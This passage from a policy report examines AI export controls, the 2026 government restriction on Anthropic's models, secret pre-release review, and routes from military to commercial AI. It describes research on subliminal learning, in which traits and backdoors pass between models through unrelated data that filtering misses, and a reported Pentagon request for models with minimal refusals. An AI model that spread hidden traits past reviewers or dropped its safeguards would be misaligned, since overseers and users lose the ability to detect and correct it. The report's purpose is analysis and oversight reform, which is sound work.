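Security researchers objected most to the control on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a small program to prove that an attacker could use it, and sends the program to the manufacturer with an explanation. If the manufacturer is abroad, the explanation could require a licence, and customers would stay exposed while the researcher waited. When Commerce proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015, Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

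In December 2017, the members exempted technology that people share to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The United States issued its own rule only in October 2021, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

A licence requirement also does not guarantee a refusal. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and revoked it a year later. Israel, which licenses NSO's exports, is not a member of the arrangement.

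The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation went further. Authorities can require a licence even for an unlisted surveillance product if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities. These rules apply to products specially designed for covert surveillance, so a supplier can argue that they don't cover a general data analysis tool.

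The EU regulation provides for a review of a tool's likely effect on people's rights only when the tool leaves the EU. A company can sell the same product to a police force in its own country without this review. Similarly, the American rules would not have covered Baltimore's purchases of phone trackers and aerial surveillance from American companies.

### The rule on model weights

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration extended dual-use controls to the weights of the most advanced AI models. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California later used in its safety law. Exporters would need a licence for most countries, though companies based in the United States or 18 close partner countries could receive the weights more easily.

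The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models less capable than the best published one. A developer could therefore avoid the rule by publishing its model's weights, the one kind of release a developer cannot undo. The exclusion of published weights followed the long-standing policy on published information, but that policy was designed for research papers, whose readers still have to build something before they can use what they read.

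On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration was not enforcing the model controls it had inherited.

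### The letter to Anthropic

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. This section of the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

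Ten days later, Commerce imposed a mandatory restriction. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed by the non-profit Protect Democracy in a lawsuit over government records. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut down both models for everyone.

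Export rules therefore had the effect of a domestic ban, although their text gave the government no direct power over American users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence for exports, re-exports and "in-country" transfers. In the dual-use rules, "in-country" means within a foreign country.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security explains that the department often sends these to chip companies about particular customers, sometimes before it publishes a general rule. No earlier letter had applied so broadly. The January 2025 rule had covered only the weights, so foreigners could still have used a controlled model on its developer's servers. The June letter covered use as well.

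Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain its models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the concern was about ways to bypass its safeguards. It called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them.

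Experts disagreed about whether the letter was lawful. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more sceptical. The dual-use rules cover the "release" of technology, and someone who uses a model on a company's server does not receive its weights. Commerce might answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). The essay compares this to reconstructing the technology behind ordinary software sold in machine-readable form. Buyers can sometimes do so with great effort, but the law does not treat the sale as a release.

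In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the evidence and the legal basis. They asked whether other available models had the same abilities and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard. They also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies.

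In late June, Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the new letter, according to which Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials.

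Export law therefore led to a safety check on a commercial product, and that check may better protect civilian users. But Commerce was concerned about foreign military users, not the wider risks that civilian AI law covers.

### Is this secret licensing?

A licensing system would require developers to get permission before they release a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order created such a system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees but concedes that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate".

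Critics' best evidence is that OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model to everyone in early July, after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

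Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, defended the government's approach at a House hearing (S&P Global, 2026). He said that Commerce had acted on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that an is-informed letter does not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official said officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as "a last resort". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts still asked the government to lift the restrictions.

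The government is right about the formal law. No statute requires a developer to submit a model before release, and the letter did not violate the order's ban on licensing, because Commerce's power to send it comes from a separate export statute. But Kessler also told the hearing that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's process. A developer that refuses to take part risks a similar letter, so the critics' description is fair for companies with the most advanced closed models. It does not fit the rest of the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and will probably not cover many companies with less advanced systems.

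Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and fair. Some critics suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic because the two were in a dispute over Pentagon contracts. The letter does not prove this, but a published standard that applied to every developer would make the suspicion easier to test.

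The charge of secrecy is easier to prove. The government finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and showed it to selected companies on 4 August. Attendees included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). McGuire objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Axios reports that the framework does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk, so even a developer that has read it may be unsure whether it applies.

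Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when agencies did not produce it. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The messages date from 25 June, more than a month before the framework's date of 31 July, so officials were already approving partners while they were still writing the rules.

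The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and reveal confidential business information, because it had drawn up the lists of partners from the companies' customer lists. Business confidentiality is a good reason to withhold customers' names, but a much weaker one to withhold the framework. The June order classifies only the test of cyber abilities. In August a White House official had suggested that the framework was unclassified but that this was no reason to "broadcast" it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), accepted that the test might need to be secret but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

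### What the government learns from early access

Early access gives security agencies knowledge the public does not have. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participating companies may have to answer questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. The order does not require officials to publish the answers.

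The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not make test results public either. Without government testing, only the developer would know about many of the risks. Early review could therefore make civilians safer while widening the gap between what they know and what the state knows.

Outside researchers can close part of that gap quickly by testing a model once it is on sale. They still cannot see the classified test or compare their results with the government's. They also cannot examine a model that only trusted partners can use, and the government keeps those partners' names secret. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives one political party early access and denies it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if it did.

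The NSA's conflicting duties could make the gap more dangerous. It defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and its director decides which models the programme covers. An agency that learned of a software flaw through early access could report it or keep it for its own use, as the NSA reportedly kept the flaw behind EternalBlue. The order encourages reporting by creating a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service warns that the amount of sensitive information held in government systems could attract attackers.

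The programme also creates a route from secret work into commercial AI. Under the order, officials may share the results of the classified test with developers "as appropriate". If officials told a developer that its model could break into hospital networks, the developer could add a safeguard before release. Hospitals would benefit, but they and civilian regulators might not know that a security agency's test had led to the change, or what else the agency had found.

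## What passes between military and commercial AI today?

Most AI technology now moves from commercial developers to the armed forces, which adapt it. Developers can bring some of what they learn from military work back to their commercial products. American contracts let companies receive military test data and place engineers inside military units, and there is no known ban on using the lessons commercially. There is also no public evidence that a commercial model has changed as a result. But experiments show that one model can pick up another's habits from data that look unrelated to them, so even a developer might not notice that a commercial model had picked up habits from a military one.

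### The leading models are commercial

When the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, it described its approach as "commercial-first". In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, the White House went further and told agencies to change how they buy AI to close "the capability gap" between the models the public can use and the often weaker ones that security staff can use.

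A US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which could not run agents or read an inbox, rather than the models.

That platform, GenAI.mil, handles sensitive but unclassified work and opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), which 3 million people can use (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). The military versions appear to be only lightly adapted. Officials advertised ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience" for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

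Commercial companies also supply the classified networks. Besides OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists five companies that signed up in May 2026: the chip maker Nvidia, the cloud providers Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Their products may run at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and at Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

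Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by September 2026 it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to competitors' models. He called relying on one model a mistake. The speed of the switch suggests that most of this work did not need abilities found only in a specially built military model.

Smaller defence companies also start from other people's models. Sherman Williams, an investor in such companies, told Defense One (2026) that they "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". They adapt openly available models to classified or unreliable networks, where a model that is 85 percent as capable is more useful than a better one in a data centre that soldiers cannot connect to. Williams has money in the sector, but his claim is modest. If it is right, these companies mostly produce methods for adapting models to difficult conditions,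 and some of those methods could also be useful on a ship or in a rural hospital.

### What the prototype contracts allow

The four contracts of July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, paid for prototypes in logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". These became the basis for tools the Pentagon now uses on classified networks. More than 400 pages of contract documents became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for them.

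All four contracts have an "information sharing" clause that applies to both the Pentagon and the companies. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, mission briefings, and its plans for adopting AI.

In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what they expect to build next. Google also agreed to brief it on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join officials in tabletop exercises that simulate real situations.

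Under the contracts, the military briefings should "inform development / release of technologies", which could mean the prototypes alone or everything the companies release. The stated hope for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" is equally ambiguous. Elsewhere in the contracts, "frontier AI models" refers to the companies' own upcoming products, which favours the broader reading. But the project's purpose is to build military tools, and the examples that follow the phrase are intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, which favours the narrower one. Even the narrower reading does not forbid a company from applying what it learns to its commercial models.

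The companies must also forecast the risks of their upcoming models, so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the dangers of their own products. Her criticism applies to civilian regulation too, since the EU lets most providers assess their own high-risk systems. But with these forecasts, the Pentagon may learn of a commercial model's dangers before civilian customers do, and it has no general duty to tell them.

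Later amendments added new deliverables, which the government blacked out, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An amendment of 27 February 2026 put OpenAI's technology on classified networks and added the provision for its engineers to work inside military units. The equivalent documents for Google and xAI were not public when The Intercept published its report, so their terms may differ.

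### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Version P00003 of OpenAI's contract includes a request for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they ever agreed to this.

The Intercept has some good evidence that the document with the clause was the signed contract. The outlet had asked only for final contracts, and the Pentagon marked none of the documents as drafts. In a separate paper, signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to the contents of version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed at first that the document with the clause was the signed contract.

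The lawyer withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and said some days later that the document was not the final version. OpenAI said that the department had proposed the wording and took it out after the company rejected it. If so, the paper of 6 February refers to a different text under the same version number. The Pentagon said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract. This denial is narrower than OpenAI's statement that it had "never agreed" to such language, because a contract replaced by a later amendment may no longer be active. Neither side gave The Intercept the final text, which would settle the matter.

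Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for such a model. What the phrase means is less clear. Khlaaf thinks it probably refers to "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, because some refusals make no sense for an army. For example, the public version of ChatGPT will not help to prioritise targets for drone strikes, but a military planner may be allowed to ask for that. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the February amendment, that it supplies no models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. A model could satisfy that statement and still refuse very little on military subjects. Nothing public shows that OpenAI has offered civilian customers a similar version.

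### Training on classified data

Until 2026, the large language models on classified networks could process secret documents but were not trained on them. Summarising an intelligence report does not change a model's weights, so the model retains nothing from it. Training the model on the report can store some of its content in the weights.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning this kind of training. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites that report, companies would supply copies of their models for training in a data centre that the government has approved for secret work. The Pentagon would first test how well the copies did with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Company staff would see the secret data only in rare cases, and only with a security clearance.

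The Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data. Neither The Decoder's account nor Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* specifies who would own the trained copy of the model or the methods engineers developed during training. Both are more valuable to a commercial developer than the data. A company has little use for a surveillance report about a particular village, but it could use a better way to train a model on scarce, contradictory reports in several languages.

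Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was more worried about leaks inside the department. If many offices share one model, someone without the right clearance might get secrets out of it by asking. Mehta did not expect the information to reach the public, because the trained copies would be for military use only. His assessment is fair for the data, but it does not address the methods.

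Neither the Pentagon nor the companies appear to have announced that the training has begun. The "military-tuned" models that staff were using in September 2026 ran on GenAI.mil, which holds no classified data, so they are not evidence that it has begun.

### Joint research and model exchanges

NSPM-11 provides for a more direct route into commercial AI. The Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies were to form partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026 to protect the country's most advanced AI. The partners may share intelligence about threats, attack models together to find weaknesses, help vet staff and do security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". One aim is to stop rivals from copying a model's abilities by training on its answers.

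This research is meant to protect the commercial models themselves. If the NSA helps a company find a weakness in its systems, the company will presumably fix it for everyone. As with the NSA's private advice on the Data Encryption Standard, customers would not know what the agency had contributed or whether it had withheld anything.

The memorandum also orders "joint AI data and model exchanges" across separate secure networks. These serve the "national security enterprise", which the memorandum defines as the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a security role, but not companies. The exchanges would let a model built for one agency spread to others, but a commercial developer would need further permission to take out any data or models.

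People may move between military and commercial AI more easily. NSPM-11 calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government who would help with national security problems when needed. Reservists normally return to their ordinary jobs, and many of these jobs would presumably be at AI companies.

### European defence projects

The European Defence Fund pays companies to develop AI for military use from the start, so a new technique could appear in a defence project before it reaches the civilian market. The Fund's FaRADAI project is developing AI that copes with scarce data, and its EU-GUARDIAN project is developing automated handling of cyber incidents. Civilian organisations such as banks and power companies would want both technologies.

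Such techniques could reach civilian use through Indra's IndraMind or Hensoldt's mission computers. Indra also offers IndraMind for civilian infrastructure. Hensoldt's computers can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, though the company denies any civilian use. When Besliu asked about FaRADAI, Hensoldt referred the questions to the project's coordinator and the responsible EU authority.

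None of this shows that IndraMind contains anything from EU-GUARDIAN. A company that is good at automating network defence would probably sell it to both military and commercial customers. A transfer between the two products is possible, but the evidence so far consists of their similarity and an unanswered question.

### The routes back to commercial models

The table treats a route as permitted if a contract allows it or if no published term forbids it.

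| Route | Status | Deciding term or statement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained on classified data | Barred | Secrecy rules, and the plan to keep the copies for military use |
| Weights tuned on unclassified military data | Permitted but not shown | No published term |
| Users' data from ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Barred | OpenAI's public promise |
| Test sets and mission briefings | Permitted but not shown | Information-sharing clause in all four 2025 contracts |
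| Know-how | Permitted but not shown | OpenAI's February 2026 amendment; NSPM-11 on joint research |
| Revenue | Documented | The 2025 awards |
| Usage policies | Documented change, unproven cause | OpenAI's 2024 and Google's 2025 revisions |

**Weights.** A company could hardly sell the public a model trained on secret reports, since users might extract the secrets. It is less clear whether it could sell a version tuned on, say, unclassified logistics manuals. Under NSPM-11, a company may not materially change a system that the military relies on without the government's approval, but that rule protects the military's copy and does not stop the company from building on its own. The main obstacle may be commercial, because these versions start from models the company already sells, and developers replace their models so often that last year's military version would be a poor base for next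 year's product.

**Data.** OpenAI promised to keep data from its isolated version of ChatGPT in the government's environment and not to use them to train or improve its public or commercial models, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. This is the clearest ban on any of the routes between military and commercial AI. It covers the prompts staff type and the documents they upload. It may not cover a test set the Pentagon hands over under a contract, or what an engineer remembers about the system's failures. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI keeps the promise, because they do not see its training data.

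**Test sets.** A test set can improve a model without becoming training data. Suppose a military test shows that a model misses a third of the contradictions between two long reports. The company can try several training methods on ordinary civilian text and keep whichever one lowers that figure most. It can do this while keeping any promise not to train on military data. The contracts permit companies to receive such tests. The companies have not published any results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were hard enough for the companies to learn anything new from them.

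**Know-how.** OpenAI runs and updates its own safety filters on the classified system from the cloud. It says that cleared safety researchers will "help improve systems over time". Anthropic, by contrast, could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. Closer supervision should make OpenAI's limits easier to enforce, but it also lets the company learn more about how its models fail in secret work, which it could use in its commercial work. The Pentagon also planned a working group in which AI developers, cloud companies and military officials would discuss new capabilities, so some lessons could spread to other companies.

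Some of these lessons are public. Michael told reporters that users of the Maven military system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model, and found Grok much faster than both. He was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, so his account is not neutral, but competitors could learn from it what a demanding customer wants.

Revenue is the best-documented route from military to commercial AI, and the least worrying, because money doesn't transfer hidden abilities or habits. A company that received the full $200 million over two years would average $100 million a year, and it could spend any profit as it liked, including on commercial models. The sums are also too small to give the Pentagon the power it had over chip makers in 1962, when it and NASA were almost the only customers.

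**Usage policies.** Until 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses. In 2025, Google dropped a similar pledge, which had ruled out surveillance and technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Both companies changed their general rules, so the changes affected more than one military customer. OpenAI changed its terms more than a year before its Pentagon contract, so work under that contract cannot have caused the change, though the hope of such contracts may have. The effect on ordinary users seems limited so far. Companies still forbid the public to use their models to develop weapons of mass destruction, and the public ChatGPT still refused the request about drone strikes.

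Military work is therefore most likely to improve a commercial model through test sets and know-how. Both meet the third and fourth of the five conditions only if the lesson learned is new and general, which cannot be determined from the published documents.

### How traits pass through unrelated data

Text written by a military model could also pass the model's traits to a commercial one. Developers often train one model on the output of another, and they can screen that output for anything secret or harmful. But a model can pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to that trait, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

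Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published the work in Nature in 2026. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment, which goes as follows:

1. Take a language model and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. Remove any answer that refers to owls.
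4. Take a fresh copy of the same model, the student, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student tends to name the owl, even though the teacher's data contained only numbers. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when both models came from the same base model, but not when they started from different random weights.

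In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals and 10,000 number lists for each student. They asked each student 50 questions and collected 100 answers to each. With one set of training choices, a Qwen model named the wolf about 50 percent of the time, up from a baseline of about 9 percent.

Blank and colleagues explain how numbers can carry a preference. As a model reads a prompt, it produces long lists of internal values called activations. An instruction to love owls shifts these values in a fairly consistent direction, which the researchers calculate as an average over many prompts *x*:

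v = average of [h(owl instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Here *h* stands for the activations. The shift *v* makes the teacher favour owls and also slightly changes which numbers it generates. A student can learn to copy those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which also gives it a preference for owls. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it was generating its lists, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Undoing the corresponding shift in trained students removed more than half of the effect.

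This also explains why some traits do not pass. Four of 16 animals produced no usable shift in a Qwen model, and student models did not acquire a preference for any of those four.

#### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small add-on to its weights, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons. It vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One group of student models trained under the line "You are ChatGPT" named the wolf 98 percent of the time when the test began with that line, and less than 1 percent of the time when it began with Qwen's usual one.

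In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect to be more general. A preference passed from teacher to student when they trained all of a model's weights, and also between models that did not share a base. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small open models, and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher.

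| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the chosen animal. The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one when the student learns from number lists. Some of the strongest results between different models came after very long training, which also made the students worse at ordinary language.

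Tang and colleagues also tried a method that developers increasingly use, in which the student writes some text and the teacher then gives a probability for each possible next word at every point in it. This provides the student with much more information than finished text does. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a few hundred distinct pieces of text produced about 90 percent of the effect of 20,000. So a company would not need much material for a trait to spread.

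Number lists are also an unusually narrow kind of text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by meaning may not be enough to prevent subliminal learning, which can survive when another model faithfully paraphrases the text.

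#### What this means for military models

The effect is strongest between models that share a base model, as a company's military and commercial models are likely to do. Suppose the company in the opening example has tuned its military version to refuse fewer requests, and then uses that version to write programming exercises to train its next commercial model. The exercises contain no secrets and nothing about war, so a reviewer would approve them. The new model, used by a hospital or a school, might still refuse fewer requests than the company intended.

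Nobody has shown that this has happened. The company would first have to train another model on the military version's output, and it has little reason to when its ordinary models write programming exercises just as well. OpenAI's promise about GenAI.mil would rule out using text from that system, but it would not clearly apply to a copy of the tuned model running elsewhere.

The experiments also differ from this case in that most of them concern a liking for animals, trees or colours in fairly small models, and a readiness to refuse may not pass in the same way. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites studies in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) passed between models. The risk therefore extends beyond harmless preferences, but its size in a large commercial model is unknown.

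The developer is in the best position to guard against it. Earlier researchers traced much of the effect to the few places in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different words, and students mostly failed to pick up the trait when those places were left out of the training. A developer that has both the military and the commercial version can find those places by comparing the two. This may not work for every model, since Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia much of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number.

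*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes another method for identifying an acquired trait, using the changes that fine-tuning made to the student model's weights. The method does not require the training data, so secrecy about a military project would not prevent an inspection. But the inspector would need both the base model and the fine-tuning changes, and for a closed commercial model only the developer has both.

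## What could close the gaps, and at what cost?

No single reform would close every route from exempt work to commercial AI. Rules requiring developers to keep records and declare what they reuse would probably achieve the most for their cost, because they could cover test results and know-how as well as finished systems. Building separate military models would cost far more and might leave military AI under fewer rules than it has now. The US Congress had passed none of the relevant bills by autumn 2026, and most of them address other dangers.

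### Narrower exemptions

The most direct reform is to shrink the exemption. According to EDRi, ECNL and Stop Killer Robots feared that systems the AI Act bans as too dangerous could be "recycled" for national security, and they wanted risk assessments before and during military use. An open letter published by Amnesty International (2023) also opposed a "blanket national security exemption". ECNL's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* names seven groups that endorsed its proposals.

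If the exemption were narrower, the first condition would no longer hold, because civilian rules would cover some of the work. If a separate military law required equivalent assessments, the second would no longer hold, and a member state could pass such a law without waiting for the EU. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025) presents recommendations by a Slovenian group, Danes je nov dan, for stricter safeguards and more open oversight in Slovenia. A statute would be harder to undo than the Biden administration's framework for national security AI, which lasted less than 20 months.

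Governments object that the EU has no power over national security, but this argument is weaker for private suppliers because the Court of Justice has applied EU law to companies doing security work. A stronger objection is that the assessments would miss most of what reaches commercial AI. An assessor would check whether the ministry's tool might misidentify people, but would have no reason to check whether the company later reused a fix from that tool in a model for banks.

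The assessments might also be poor. According to Computer Weekly, an ECNL study criticised the final act's impact assessment requirements as weak even for the systems the act covers.

### Development records under seal

A developer could keep records of exempt work that nobody outside the project reads until the technology moves into civilian use. The procedure might work like this:

1. During the project, the developer records its data sources, training steps and test results.
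2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and deposits the code with a civilian regulator.
3. The file itself stays in the ministry's secure storage.
4. When someone wants to sell or use the system for a civilian purpose, a cleared assessor opens the file and checks it against the fingerprint.

This would mean the fifth condition no longer holds for finished systems. It would also answer the complaint that an assessment at re-entry comes too late, because the evidence would still exist. A fingerprint would stop a developer from rewriting the record afterwards, though it can't show that the original record was honest or complete.

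The AI Act already does something similar for police and migration authorities that build their own high-risk systems. The technical documentation stays on the authority's premises, and only regulators' staff with the right security clearance may read it.

Requiring developers to document their systems should cost little where armies already demand good records. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) call traceability, the documentation of everything that goes into a system during development, a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. They want it to be mandatory for all military AI. They argue that commercial models lack it because outsiders cannot trace all the data or the people who labelled it. A company could therefore document how it tuned a military version but still have gaps in its records of the original model.

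The main weakness is that regulators can open the sealed file only when someone declares a civilian use. A company that uses a ministry's error reports to improve its commercial model never has to declare one. Legislators could let regulators ask for the file whenever the company updates a related commercial model. Ministries would then face many more requests, and might respond by recording less.

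### Inspectors with security clearance

Inspectors with security clearances could remove the second condition by enforcing rules inside the exempted area, and the fifth by examining technology as it leaves. Several existing bodies could do part of this work.

| Body | What it can already examine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| US Government Accountability Office | Defence programmes and contracts, including classified ones | Makes recommendations but cannot enforce them |
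| Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Tests of major weapons programmes | Many AI tools are not major programmes; Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025 |
| US Defense Contract Management Agency | Contractors' production sites | Checks compliance with the contract, not with civilian law |
| British judicial commissioners | Intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers | No duty to assess AI models |
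| EU regulators with cleared staff | Documentation of AI that police and migration authorities build | No power over exempt military systems |

NATO is a weaker candidate. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certificate for responsible military AI, but the Atlantic Council points out that NATO cannot enforce it. Member states would have to police themselves or give the job to someone else.

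*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies. It cites as precedents the Defense Contract Management Agency's staff in weapons factories and federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. An examiner based at the company could see both its military and its commercial work, while an inspector at the ministry would see only the military work. The examiner could ask why the company had changed its training method, or check whether traits had passed between the military and commercial versions of a model.

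However, inspectors may not stay independent if the government they inspect can revoke their clearance. Secrecy would also limit what they could tell a hospital or its regulator about a fault. Legislators could let them publish a bare finding, such as "failed", and keep the reasons in a secret annex. NIST reviewed the Dual EC algorithm but relied on the NSA's expertise, which suggests that inspectors would also need enough technical knowledge to disagree with the people they inspect.

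### Separate military models

Khlaaf and colleagues suggested that governments might need to keep military AI completely separate from commercial models. Their main concerns were military security and the people an army might target. Commercial models learn from personal data that can help identify targets. Attackers can corrupt a model by planting material on the web that developers then collect for training, and can extract some training data by querying the finished model. Khlaaf and colleagues quoted the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

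Separation would keep the military's weights in military use, so the fourth condition would no longer hold for model weights. It would also make it harder for hidden traits to spread, since the effects in the subliminal learning experiments were much weaker between models with different starting weights. It would do little to stop know-how from spreading unless the two models also had separate staff.

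The paper recommends assessing whether military-only models are feasible and more accurate, but acknowledges that they would still make mistakes and could leak training data.

The Pentagon's turn to commercial models since 2024 has made it harder to separate military models from civilian ones. A military-only model would have to keep up with commercial products whose improvements civilian customers fund, and staff would resent using a worse tool. Smaller models built for a single purpose are more realistic. Khlaaf and colleagues note that a model built for one military purpose can be more effective at its task than a general one, and NSPM-11 still lets agencies build their own AI where security requires it.

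Cost is a serious objection to military-only models, but the loss of civilian oversight is a stronger one. If only the army used a model, there would be no commercial version to which the EU's duties on general-purpose models could apply.

### Civilian rules already reach defence

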